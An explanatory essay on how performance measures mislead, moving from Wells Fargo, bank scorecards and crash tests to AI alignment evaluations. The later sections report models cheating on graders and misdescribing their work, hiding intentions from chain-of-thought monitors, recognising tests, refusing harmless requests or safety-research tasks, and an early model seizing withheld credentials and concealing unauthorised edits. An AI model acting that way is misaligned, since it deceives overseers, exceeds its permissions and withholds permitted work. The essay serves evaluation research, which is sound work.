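Wells Fargo, a large American bank, was proud of its cross-selling, the sale of additional products to existing customers. Investors could track its success by the average number of products per household, which was about six. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had never authorized, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors commissioned, traces how sales goals led to these accounts.

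Leaders of the bank's retail division set sales goals that rose every year and passed them down to regions, districts and branches. They often expected only half of the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers by sales, and bankers received bonuses for selling more. In early 2012, the quarterly bonus was $250 for selling about nine products a day, $500 for 11 and $800 for 13.

The goals became harder to meet partly because earlier sales included accounts that nobody needed. Suppose a branch opens 100 accounts, of which 90 are useful, and its goal rises by 10% a year. If demand for useful accounts stays the same, the branch needs 20 useless ones to meet its goal the next year and 31 the year after. Some bankers opened accounts for relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24. Others sold customers duplicate accounts or opened accounts without asking.

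The division did check the quality of sales, by tracking the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a token amount of money. This funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while sales goals kept rising. From 2010, the bank could also cut a district manager's bonus if the rate fell below a set level, initially 85%. The head of the Arizona region told a subordinate to keep branches above a minimum of 87.5%, but warned that insisting on 100% would reduce sales. Employees learned to beat the quality checks too. Some moved a customer's money into a new account long enough to make it look funded. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might complain.

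Many people saw signs of trouble long before the settlement.

| Date | Who | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Retail division's leaders | More sales violations | Created a task force and began tracking funding |
| 2004 | Internal investigators | Cases of sales gaming rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 | Wrote a memo, but the division kept its sales model |
| 2012 | Regional managers | Goals encouraged useless accounts | Asked for changes, which the division's leaders resisted |
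| Late 2013 | Chief executive John Stumpf | Newspaper reports, and firings of about 1% of the division's staff a year | Saw the 1% as proof that most employees behaved well |
| February 2014 | Board | Management listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" | Accepted assurances that managers were fixing the problem |
| May 2015 | Board's risk committee | Management reported 230 firings, far below the true total | Authorized outside consultants |
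| September 2016 | Board | About 5,300 firings since 2011 | Ended sales goals and ordered the investigation |

Stumpf's reading of the 1% shows how a warning can be taken as reassurance. The figure covered only the employees the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five, about 5% of staff were breaking the rules each year. The directors could also have reacted sooner to the scale of the firings. By July 2016, the board's audit committee had received figures for 2014, 2015 and early 2016 that added up to 2,770 firings.

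The false accounts barely changed products per household, the number that investors watched. When consultants removed every account that customers had never funded, the figure for late 2013 fell only from 6.16 to 6.14. The bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 60 to 90 days, so few were in the total at any one time. They had a much larger effect on a banker's daily sales. Cheating in Chicago's schools had similarly left the citywide average almost unchanged.

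The main process was perverse learning, and selection made it worse. The bank promoted people who sold a lot, including some who had learned to inflate their sales and who then took their methods to new branches. The Arizona region rose from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, and the division's leaders then sent other managers there to study its methods. Suppression also played a part, because the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her risk officer kept the number of firings from the board.

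The funding rate could have revealed the problem years earlier. From 2008 on, it was below the year's average every January, when the bank ran its most intense sales campaign. But it was not a sufficient check. After 2009, Los Angeles had a better funding rate than the division as a whole, yet the Los Angeles and Orange County region later had the most accounts with suspected false funding. The bank could have tested more directly by having callers whose pay did not depend on the answers ask a random sample of customers whether they had requested their new accounts.

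The investigation drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents, but Tolstedt declined to take part. The directors were also judging events in which they had a role. They criticized themselves for centralizing risk management too late, not demanding detailed plans and not pressing harder for a change of leadership. But Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report had failed to find the root causes, prevent a repeat or restore trust.

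### A retail bank that kept changing its measures

Another bank, which Meyer calls GFS, tried to solve the problem by using more measures. Meyer follows its American branches through an incentive plan that ran from 1993 to 1995 and a balanced scorecard introduced in 1996. A balanced scorecard combines financial results with other measures, such as customer satisfaction.

The first plan calculated branch managers' bonuses by formula. The bank kept revising its measures, partly because managers found ways to earn bonuses without producing the results it wanted. Meyer sees a general dilemma: a single measure leads people to neglect everything else, but with many measures somebody has to decide how to combine them into an overall judgment.

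With the scorecard, the bank let supervisors weigh the measures as they saw fit. This should have made the bonus harder to game, since a manager could not calculate in advance what each action would earn. It also let supervisors consider circumstances that no formula covered. But the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one branch scores 80 on finances and 40 on customer satisfaction, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second branch wins by 65 to 60. If finances count for 80%, the first wins by 72 to 62.

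Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied the resulting bonuses in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*. They found that supervisors put most of the weight on financial results, so the scorecard was much less balanced in use than in design. Supervisors also changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and considered factors outside the scorecard. They ignored some measures that predicted later financial performance and gave weight to others that did not. Branch managers complained about favoritism and uncertainty, and the bank eventually returned to a formula, this time based only on revenue.

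The first plan suffered from perverse learning, and the scorecard suffered from suppression, because supervisors disregarded useful information that the bank had collected. The bank would have discovered this earlier with two simple analyses. It could have estimated from past bonuses how much weight each measure carried, and checked whether each measure had predicted economic performance, which is Meyer's test of a performance measure. An AI company that consults dozens of alignment metrics could likewise check which ones have ever changed a release decision, and whether those were the ones that predicted problems in later use.

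### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People wrote these case reports because something had gone wrong, which makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 refineries, 100 have a growing number of leaks. Three of those 100 explode, and so does one of the other 900. An investigator who studies only the four explosions will find that three followed a growing number of leaks, but will miss the 97 refineries that had the same sign and did not explode. The sign is still useful, because the risk is 3% for refineries with it and about 0.1% for the rest, but a manager who saw it could not have known that a disaster was coming.

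The BP reports include some of the comparisons that most case reports lack. The Baker panel found serious departures from safe practice at all five US refineries, though only Texas City had an explosion on this scale. Toledo, one of the other four, recorded 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as any of the remaining three. These facts support the panel's view that the problem was widespread, but they also mean that the same weaknesses usually did not lead to catastrophe.

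Knowing the outcome also changes which warnings stand out. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee later wrote of Wells Fargo that "there were red flags everywhere". Managers at the time saw those warnings among thousands of other messages, many of them reassuring. Even a deliberate search can miss a serious danger. A 2003 assessment of the 80 greatest accident risks at the Texas City refinery included none from the unit that exploded two years later.

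Case reports are strong evidence that a measure can mislead managers in a particular way, and they often explain how it did. They cannot establish how common this is, which requires data on many firms, including those where nothing went wrong.

### Crash tests

Such data exist for car safety, because the authorities record fatal crashes regardless of how the car performed in tests. In *Measurement for Dummies?*, Wu (2025) studied a US side-impact rule introduced in 1994. Carmakers had to pass a test with a single dummy modeled on an average man of the mid-1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. Wu asked whether cars became safer for everybody or mainly for people of that size.

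She analyzed more than 29,000 real crashes from 1991 to 2007. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*, the risk of death fell by about 72% for people close to the dummy's size and by about 41% for others. If both groups had started with ten deaths per 1,000 crashes, the first group's rate would have fallen to 2.8 and the second's to 5.9. The rule would have helped both groups but left the second about twice as likely to die as the first.

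Results differed greatly between companies, which the averages don't show. Wu judged a carmaker's commitment to safety by whether it had acted on defects before the government ordered a recall, and its skill at testing by how often its patents cited research on measurement. Companies with both traits cut deaths by about 54% across all body sizes, while companies with neither cut deaths by about 63% among people of the dummy's size, with no statistically significant improvement for anyone else.

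The second group of companies comes close to perverse learning, but their cars did become safer for the people the dummy represented. The score was wrong only as a measure of everyone's safety. These companies mostly added steel and padding, which made a car about 39 pounds heavier. Companies with stronger testing skills could measure the benefit of newer materials and tended to avoid the extra weight.

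The study cannot prove that commitment and testing skill caused the broader improvement, because companies with both traits may have differed in other ways. Other passengers may also have benefited, since a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a gain. Still, general improvements in cars or roads do not easily explain the pattern, because there is no obvious reason they would favor one body size. Analyzing deaths by height and weight, or testing with a second dummy, could have revealed the pattern much earlier. Safety officials had known for decades that male and female bodies respond differently in crashes, but the US Transportation Department did not approve a new dummy modeled on a woman until November 2025.

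Frontal crash tests have similarly overlooked back-seat passengers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American testing organization, updated one of its frontal tests to account for their protection. NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* reports that the Hyundai Sonata got the lowest possible rating on the new version in 2023. The car protected the driver well, but the dummy in the back showed likely injuries to the head or neck, chest and abdomen. Two minivans had earned IIHS's top safety award under older versions of the test, but no minivan earned it in 2025.

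Front seats may simply have improved faster, so these results do not prove that carmakers made back seats worse, or even that they designed cars around the old test. But once the test covered the problem, Hyundai fixed much of it by adding rear seat belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then loosen slightly to limit the force on the passenger. The 2025 Sonata scored far better.

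## Experiments on AI models

Wu needed years of crash records to find that some carmakers had improved safety mainly for people the size of the crash-test dummy, and carmakers differ in so many ways that the cause is still uncertain. Researchers can run a language model hundreds of times on the same task, changing one sentence of the prompt or one stage of training, to see whether the model's score still correlates with its behavior. Most of these experiments use invented scenarios, so they are more useful for finding causes than for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

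### Telling a model that it is being tested

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested Anthropic's newest public model with a honeypot, a scenario that gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, in this case by taking a shortcut that amounts to cheating. peralice ran the scenario with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

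| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. An evaluator whose test was easy to recognize as a test would rank the models correctly but greatly overstate the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.1's behavior may have changed little because the model acts the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, or because it had already taken the scenario for a test and the line added no new information. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about its scores on other tests.

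peralice calls the work "very tentative". It took a couple of days, and because such runs are expensive, it tried only one line, the most "telling" of those in an earlier post. The new post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice became less sure of that after a reader's comment and changed it.

The line may also have worked as a hint to follow the rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, nearly the same drop as Fable 5.2's. A warning can therefore reduce cheating by this much, whatever the models believe about being tested. Comparing a line that only mentions testing with one that only forbids the shortcut could separate the two explanations. Kouremetis's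 average hides large differences between models, since the prompts increased cheating in four of them.

peralice's other results are a further reason to doubt the low score. On a set of honeypots still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most scenarios, while Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about 30% of the time. At first peralice thought that the automated graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 in the remaining cases, because its own account of its work sounded honest. A closer look revealed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose grader had exploitable flaws. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the threefold gap on the honeypots mostly reflects the kind of test, though a single ordinary task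 is thin evidence for that.

Models sometimes misbehave even when they recognize a test. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, placed honeypots in four real codebases and gave several models goals that conflicted with their developers' wishes. Even arbitrary goals, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to a lot of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Models that recognized the test usually schemed less, but some still schemed. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the study can identify conditions that make scheming more likely but cannot measure how often models have such goals without being given them.

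### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A line in the prompt can make a model more aware of a test, but for many tests researchers need to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect one. They try to find out with steering. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers calculate the average difference between the lists produced by test-like prompts and those produced by ordinary ones, then add or subtract that difference while the model is working.

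Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic audited the model while suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested. The model misbehaved more often in some scenarios, although it generally did no worse than earlier Claude models. The ordinary audit score had therefore been somewhat too favorable, but the improvement over earlier models did not disappear.

Steering can also damage a model in general, so researchers need to compare this kind of result with the effect of random changes of the same size. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of sessions normally, 5% when researchers suppress its recognition of tests, and 4% when they make a random change of the same size. Only about one percentage point of the four-point increase would then be due to suppressing its recognition of tests.

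Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined what such a direction captures in six openly available models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The direction *v* is the average of *a*⁺ − *a*⁻ over the pairs, where *a*⁺ is the model's internal activity for the first prompt of a pair and *a*⁻ is its activity for the second. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed along *v*.

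At each model's best layer, this score ranked a real conversation and a test question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the real conversations and test questions came from different collections, so the score may partly reflect differences in topic and style.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and a judge model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. The internal score was also a weak predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. Yet steering models toward the test side increased their mentions of tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can influence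 what a model writes, but a company that counts only written mentions of testing may miss much of what the model represents internally.

Heidari and colleagues did not measure misbehavior, so their study cannot show how much this recognition distorts an alignment metric. Companies could estimate the distortion with experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model treats an audit as a test but hardly estimates how much better or worse this makes its behavior look. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the score, even if they know that awareness is common.

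### Comparing simulated and real sessions

Another approach is to make tests so realistic that models can't tell them from real work. Souly and colleagues tested whether their simulated environment achieved this. They started with real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One model summarized the task in each session. The researchers then ran the same tasks in the simulation, where a model played the user and invented the tool results. Because the tasks matched, any remaining difference between the real and simulated sessions had to come mostly from the environment.

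Researchers showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When asked about one session at a time, the models labeled real and simulated sessions as tests at similar rates.

Under Santos-Grueiro's limit, if 62% were the highest accuracy any method could achieve in classifying single sessions as simulated or real, the probability of any particular action could differ by at most 24 percentage points between simulation and real use. That would still be a large gap, and the true limit could be larger, because a model may respond to differences that it fails to identify when asked. Accuracy well below 50% would also be concerning, because a model that was wrong 80% of the time would be detecting a real difference but reversing the labels.

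The simulation was much less convincing when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. All the models Souly and colleagues compared still rated those sessions as more test-like than real ones. Across the sabotage scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview suggested unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it did not reason first and 17.1% when it did. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

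Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is some evidence of good behavior, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not getting caught. The models that most often noticed they were being tested also refused many of the tasks, especially research aimed at reducing models' autonomy. A model can't sabotage work it refuses to do, so refusals reduce the evidence a test provides. If a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes the rest honestly, its sabotage rate is 0 out of 40.

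### Training against covert actions

Those experiments change the model's circumstances but not the model itself. Others train a model to do better on safety tests, then check whether its behavior has really improved.

The best-known experiment is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for scheming. The team used a narrow range of situations to train two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions. It then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training, including tests for sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

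| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of testing before | Mentions of testing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions nearly disappeared, but both models also became more likely to mention in their reasoning that someone was testing them. Counterfactual tests on o3 varied whether its reasoning treated the scenario as a test, while keeping the scenario itself the same. Reasoning about being tested caused o3 to take fewer covert actions, so some of the drop may reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behavior.

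The table gives a rough limit on how much of the improvement stated recognition of testing could explain. If every session in which the trained o3 mentioned testing would otherwise have contained a covert action, its rate would have been at most 4.9% (0.4% plus 4.5%), still far below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. So most of o3's improvement, but only about a third of o4-mini's, remains under this assumption. The calculation also assumes that both percentages cover the same sessions, and it doesn't account for recognition that the models did not mention, which Heidari and colleagues' results suggest could be common.

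The team also tested anti-scheming training on a version of o4-mini that they had first trained to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. After that first training, the model took covert actions even when these didn't serve the goal. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but further adversarial testing still found cases in which the model pursued it. The team didn't make the model resist the anti-scheming training, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a model that did resist would keep more of its hidden goal.

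Later training can also undo some of the improvement. When the team continued training o4-mini on other skills, such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still less than a tenth of the original rate, but a company that tested the model only before the extra training would have underestimated the new rate by more than half.

### Penalizing bad intentions in the chain of thought

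In early 2025 OpenAI tested what happens when a company trains a model directly on a monitor's output. A reasoning model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, often after writing in its chain of thought that it intended to. A second model read the chain of thought and flagged these intentions. OpenAI then used the flags in training, reducing the first model's reward when it expressed an intention to cheat.

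The model improved moderately at first, but with continued training it kept cheating while its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. This is a particularly clear case of perverse learning because the researchers could measure the cheating separately from the monitor's alerts. As an invented example, suppose a model cheats in 400 of 1,000 sessions and the monitor flags 360 of them. After the penalty, the model cheats in 350 sessions and the monitor flags 20. Alerts have fallen by 94%, but cheating has fallen by only 12.5%.

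The experiment covered one kind of misbehavior in a setting where cheating earned a high reward. A penalty might do less harm where the model has little to gain from misbehaving. Nevertheless, OpenAI warned in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that training against the chain of thought, or against probes of internal activity, may make models better at avoiding detection. An AI company could therefore make a monitor useless by rewarding the model for satisfying it, just as Wells Fargo's funding rate became less informative once staff learned to make empty accounts look funded.

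### Letting AI researchers improve the scores

A model can also learn to satisfy a benchmark without learning to hide anything. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train better behavior into smaller models. The paper covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, writing training programs and sharing their results. Each program could train its target model, which had two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor.

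Claude tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one share is low. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of only 20%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall.

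According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The conditions favored Claude because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of so many noisy scores overstates the winner's performance, as in the example of the ten candidate models.

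#### Checks on generalization

Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether the improvement went beyond the benchmarks that Claude was optimizing. First, they tested each failure with a held-out evaluation that Claude could not access. The method with the best benchmark score beat the untrained model on this evaluation for all ten failures. Second, they chose the leading method with the best held-out result and audited it with Petri, an open-source tool for automated behavioral audits. It behaved better than the untrained model on almost every failure, whether the conversations had one, three or five turns. Finally, they applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains largely remained.

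These are good checks, but they stay close to the training target. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out tests that cover the same mechanism as the benchmarks. For deception, they studied lying under pressure, which may have a different cause from lying on instruction, so a model could pass the held-out test and still lie on instruction. For power seeking, the held-out test used new games from the same collection. The Petri audits used new scenarios, but also tested for the same mechanism. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that Claude reduced these particular failures than to the claim that it made the models aligned in general.

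Chen and colleagues also removed a safeguard to test its effect. When Claude worked on just one prompt injection benchmark, it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same model closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third it scored below the untrained model by 11.9% of the gap. The researchers then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each of which could see its score on only one benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on tests it had not used was close to zero.

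Some of the methods for resisting jailbreaks worked by teaching the model to refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A dashboard that tracked only jailbreak resistance would therefore have ranked the least useful models first.

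The check on general abilities was looser. It rejected a method only if a score clearly fell, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points because each test had only a few hundred questions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results were not fully independent because several failures shared a target model, but a real decline is still the more likely explanation. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have expected the loss to appear where the measurement was weakest.

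#### When higher scores stopped helping

Chen and colleagues also ranked methods by their benchmark scores and audited four of them for each of two failures. They ran 100 audits per method. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

| Rank by benchmark score | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
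| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Up to the middle of the ranking, higher benchmark scores went with much better behavior in the audit. Beyond that, benchmark scores kept rising but audit results barely changed. This looks like a measure losing validity within a single two-day search, but the comparison is too small to be sure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, that such small models may not be able to behave much better, or that the improvement may have continued too slowly to detect with only eight methods. Running the same comparison on a larger model would help distinguish the first two explanations.

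#### Checks on cheating

Claude sometimes tried to raise the score dishonestly. One monitor approved each program before training, and another read the full records afterward, including the chain of thought. Claude then reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, Claude had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or misled the reviewer about a forbidden step. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as a winning method.

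The 2.4% is a minimum, because it counts only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a model that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring itself. They titled the first version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that the methods preserved general capability. In the later version, they dropped "reliably", limited the claim to well-characterized failures and wrote that the methods "largely" preserved capability, which fits the evidence better.

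In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% of the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri had been an independent check on the smaller models, but here Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behavior than a similar score would have been in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues did reject any data that made the model more aware of tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests. A new audit with a different judge and different failures would compare the two models better.

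### Learning about tests without being trained on them

In the experiments so far, someone was trying to improve an alignment score. OpenAI found that a model can also become more aware of alignment tests without any alignment training.

OpenAI examined a stretch of o3's training that rewarded only ability and came before any safety training. During this stretch, the share of alignment test sessions in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on ability tests, so the model was not simply calling every test an alignment test. OpenAI also measured a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a program is metagaming if it considers what hidden checks might reward. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and ability tests.

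In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was probably not just a result of the model reasoning at greater length and mentioning more of everything. Incentives seem to have mattered more. In one test, OpenAI told the model that a score above a certain level would block its release, and the model talked about evaluation much more as training went on. There was no such increase when OpenAI said instead that a score below that level would block the release.

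In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed at a similarly high level as metagaming increased, which suggests that recognizing tests does not always make a model behave better. In one test, the model answered a private survey about its wishes and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over the training period, it reasoned more and more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

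The alignment training that followed also had mixed results. The table compares the model at the end of its ability training with the released version.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

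In the first test, metagaming and misbehavior both increased. In the second, both almost disappeared, but OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Metagaming was difficult to count because the model's vocabulary changed. During training, the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. A monitor that searched for a fixed list of words would have missed a growing share of this reasoning, and its alerts could have fallen even as metagaming became more common.

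### Performing for the test

These results fit at least two accounts of how recognizing a test affects a model's score. In the more familiar one, the model behaves well because it expects good behavior to be rewarded, so its score is too good. The counterfactual tests on o3 and Fable 5.2's response to the extra line both support this account.

But a model can also misbehave because it thinks the test calls for misbehavior. A scenario with a secret goal, an obvious opportunity and an easy-to-find password may look like a story in which the AI is supposed to be the villain. Some researchers argued in 2026 that part of the misbehavior in tests is this kind of role-playing, which would make the score worse than the model deserves. OpenAI describes a related mistake, in which a model correctly recognizes an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.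 That could also explain why some models in the Google DeepMind study misbehaved after recognizing the test.

The two accounts predict different effects from making a scenario more realistic. Removing the signs of a test should increase misbehavior if the model was behaving well for the evaluator, and decrease it if the model was misbehaving because it was playing a role. Both may be true of the same model in different scenarios. The increases and decreases could then cancel out, leaving the average unchanged even though every individual result was wrong. A company would therefore have to report the effect separately for each kind of scenario.

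Even a perfectly realistic honeypot cannot by itself predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary work. That rate depends on how often an opportunity arises and how often the model takes it, and honeypots measure only the second. A model that takes a tempting shortcut in 34% of honeypot tests, and does the same in real use, will cheat in about one session in 3,000 if shortcuts appear in one session in 1,000. It will cheat in about one session in 60 if they appear in one session in 20.

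Records of real use include both factors but can't be used to separate them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. Laboratory scenarios can also leave out the situation that turns out to matter. After its models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It then added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution.

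## AI company records compared with model behavior in use

Anthropic publishes scores for its models before release and has described some of what the models did in practice, so outsiders can compare the two. Most of the public examples come from Anthropic. Companies that disclose less give outsiders less to compare, so these examples are not evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse than others. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credited the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

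### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may lead clients up harder climbs and so put them in more danger than a careless novice would.

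Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the most concerning early behavior appeared during internal use in complex settings, not in the evaluation suite. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. One found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history.

For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known then how much risk the model posed.

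All the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the released model. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalized actions such as taking extra permissions, and it found no clear cover-ups by the released model. Even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. The audit may therefore have ranked the models correctly but revealed too little about how serious the rare failures would be.

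Those failures were also too rare for an audit to catch reliably. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. An audit of 4,100 ordinary sessions would have had at most a 0.4% chance of including one. Anthropic's audits concentrate on risky situations, which raises that chance by an unknown amount.

Mythos Preview, the best-aligned model, did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on at least one outside test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was more likely to give answers that misrepresented its reasoning. In this kind of test, the model takes over a session that already contains some sabotage, so the test can show whether a model will continue bad behavior but not whether it would start it.

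Anthropic also tests its audits by training models to misbehave and checking whether the audit detects the misbehavior. It had done this four times by April. The audit succeeded in the first three exercises but failed in the latest, in which the model added bugs to code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit sessions did not create that condition. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behavior, which is a good argument for using both audits and monitoring.

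### Chains of thought visible to the reward code

Anthropic tries not to train models on their chains of thought, because the models may learn to hide their plans, as happened in OpenAI's experiment. But while developing Mythos Preview, the company discovered that, because of an error, the code that calculated the reward could read the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Opus 4.7.

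Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The conditions were milder than in OpenAI's experiment, where the penalties were deliberate. One worrying result came from a test in which the model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time while writing long chains of thought, whereas earlier models almost never did. The error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of those earlier models, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error. Greater general ability is at least as plausible.

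In a follow-up on August 31, Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training software. It had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April to rebuild the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

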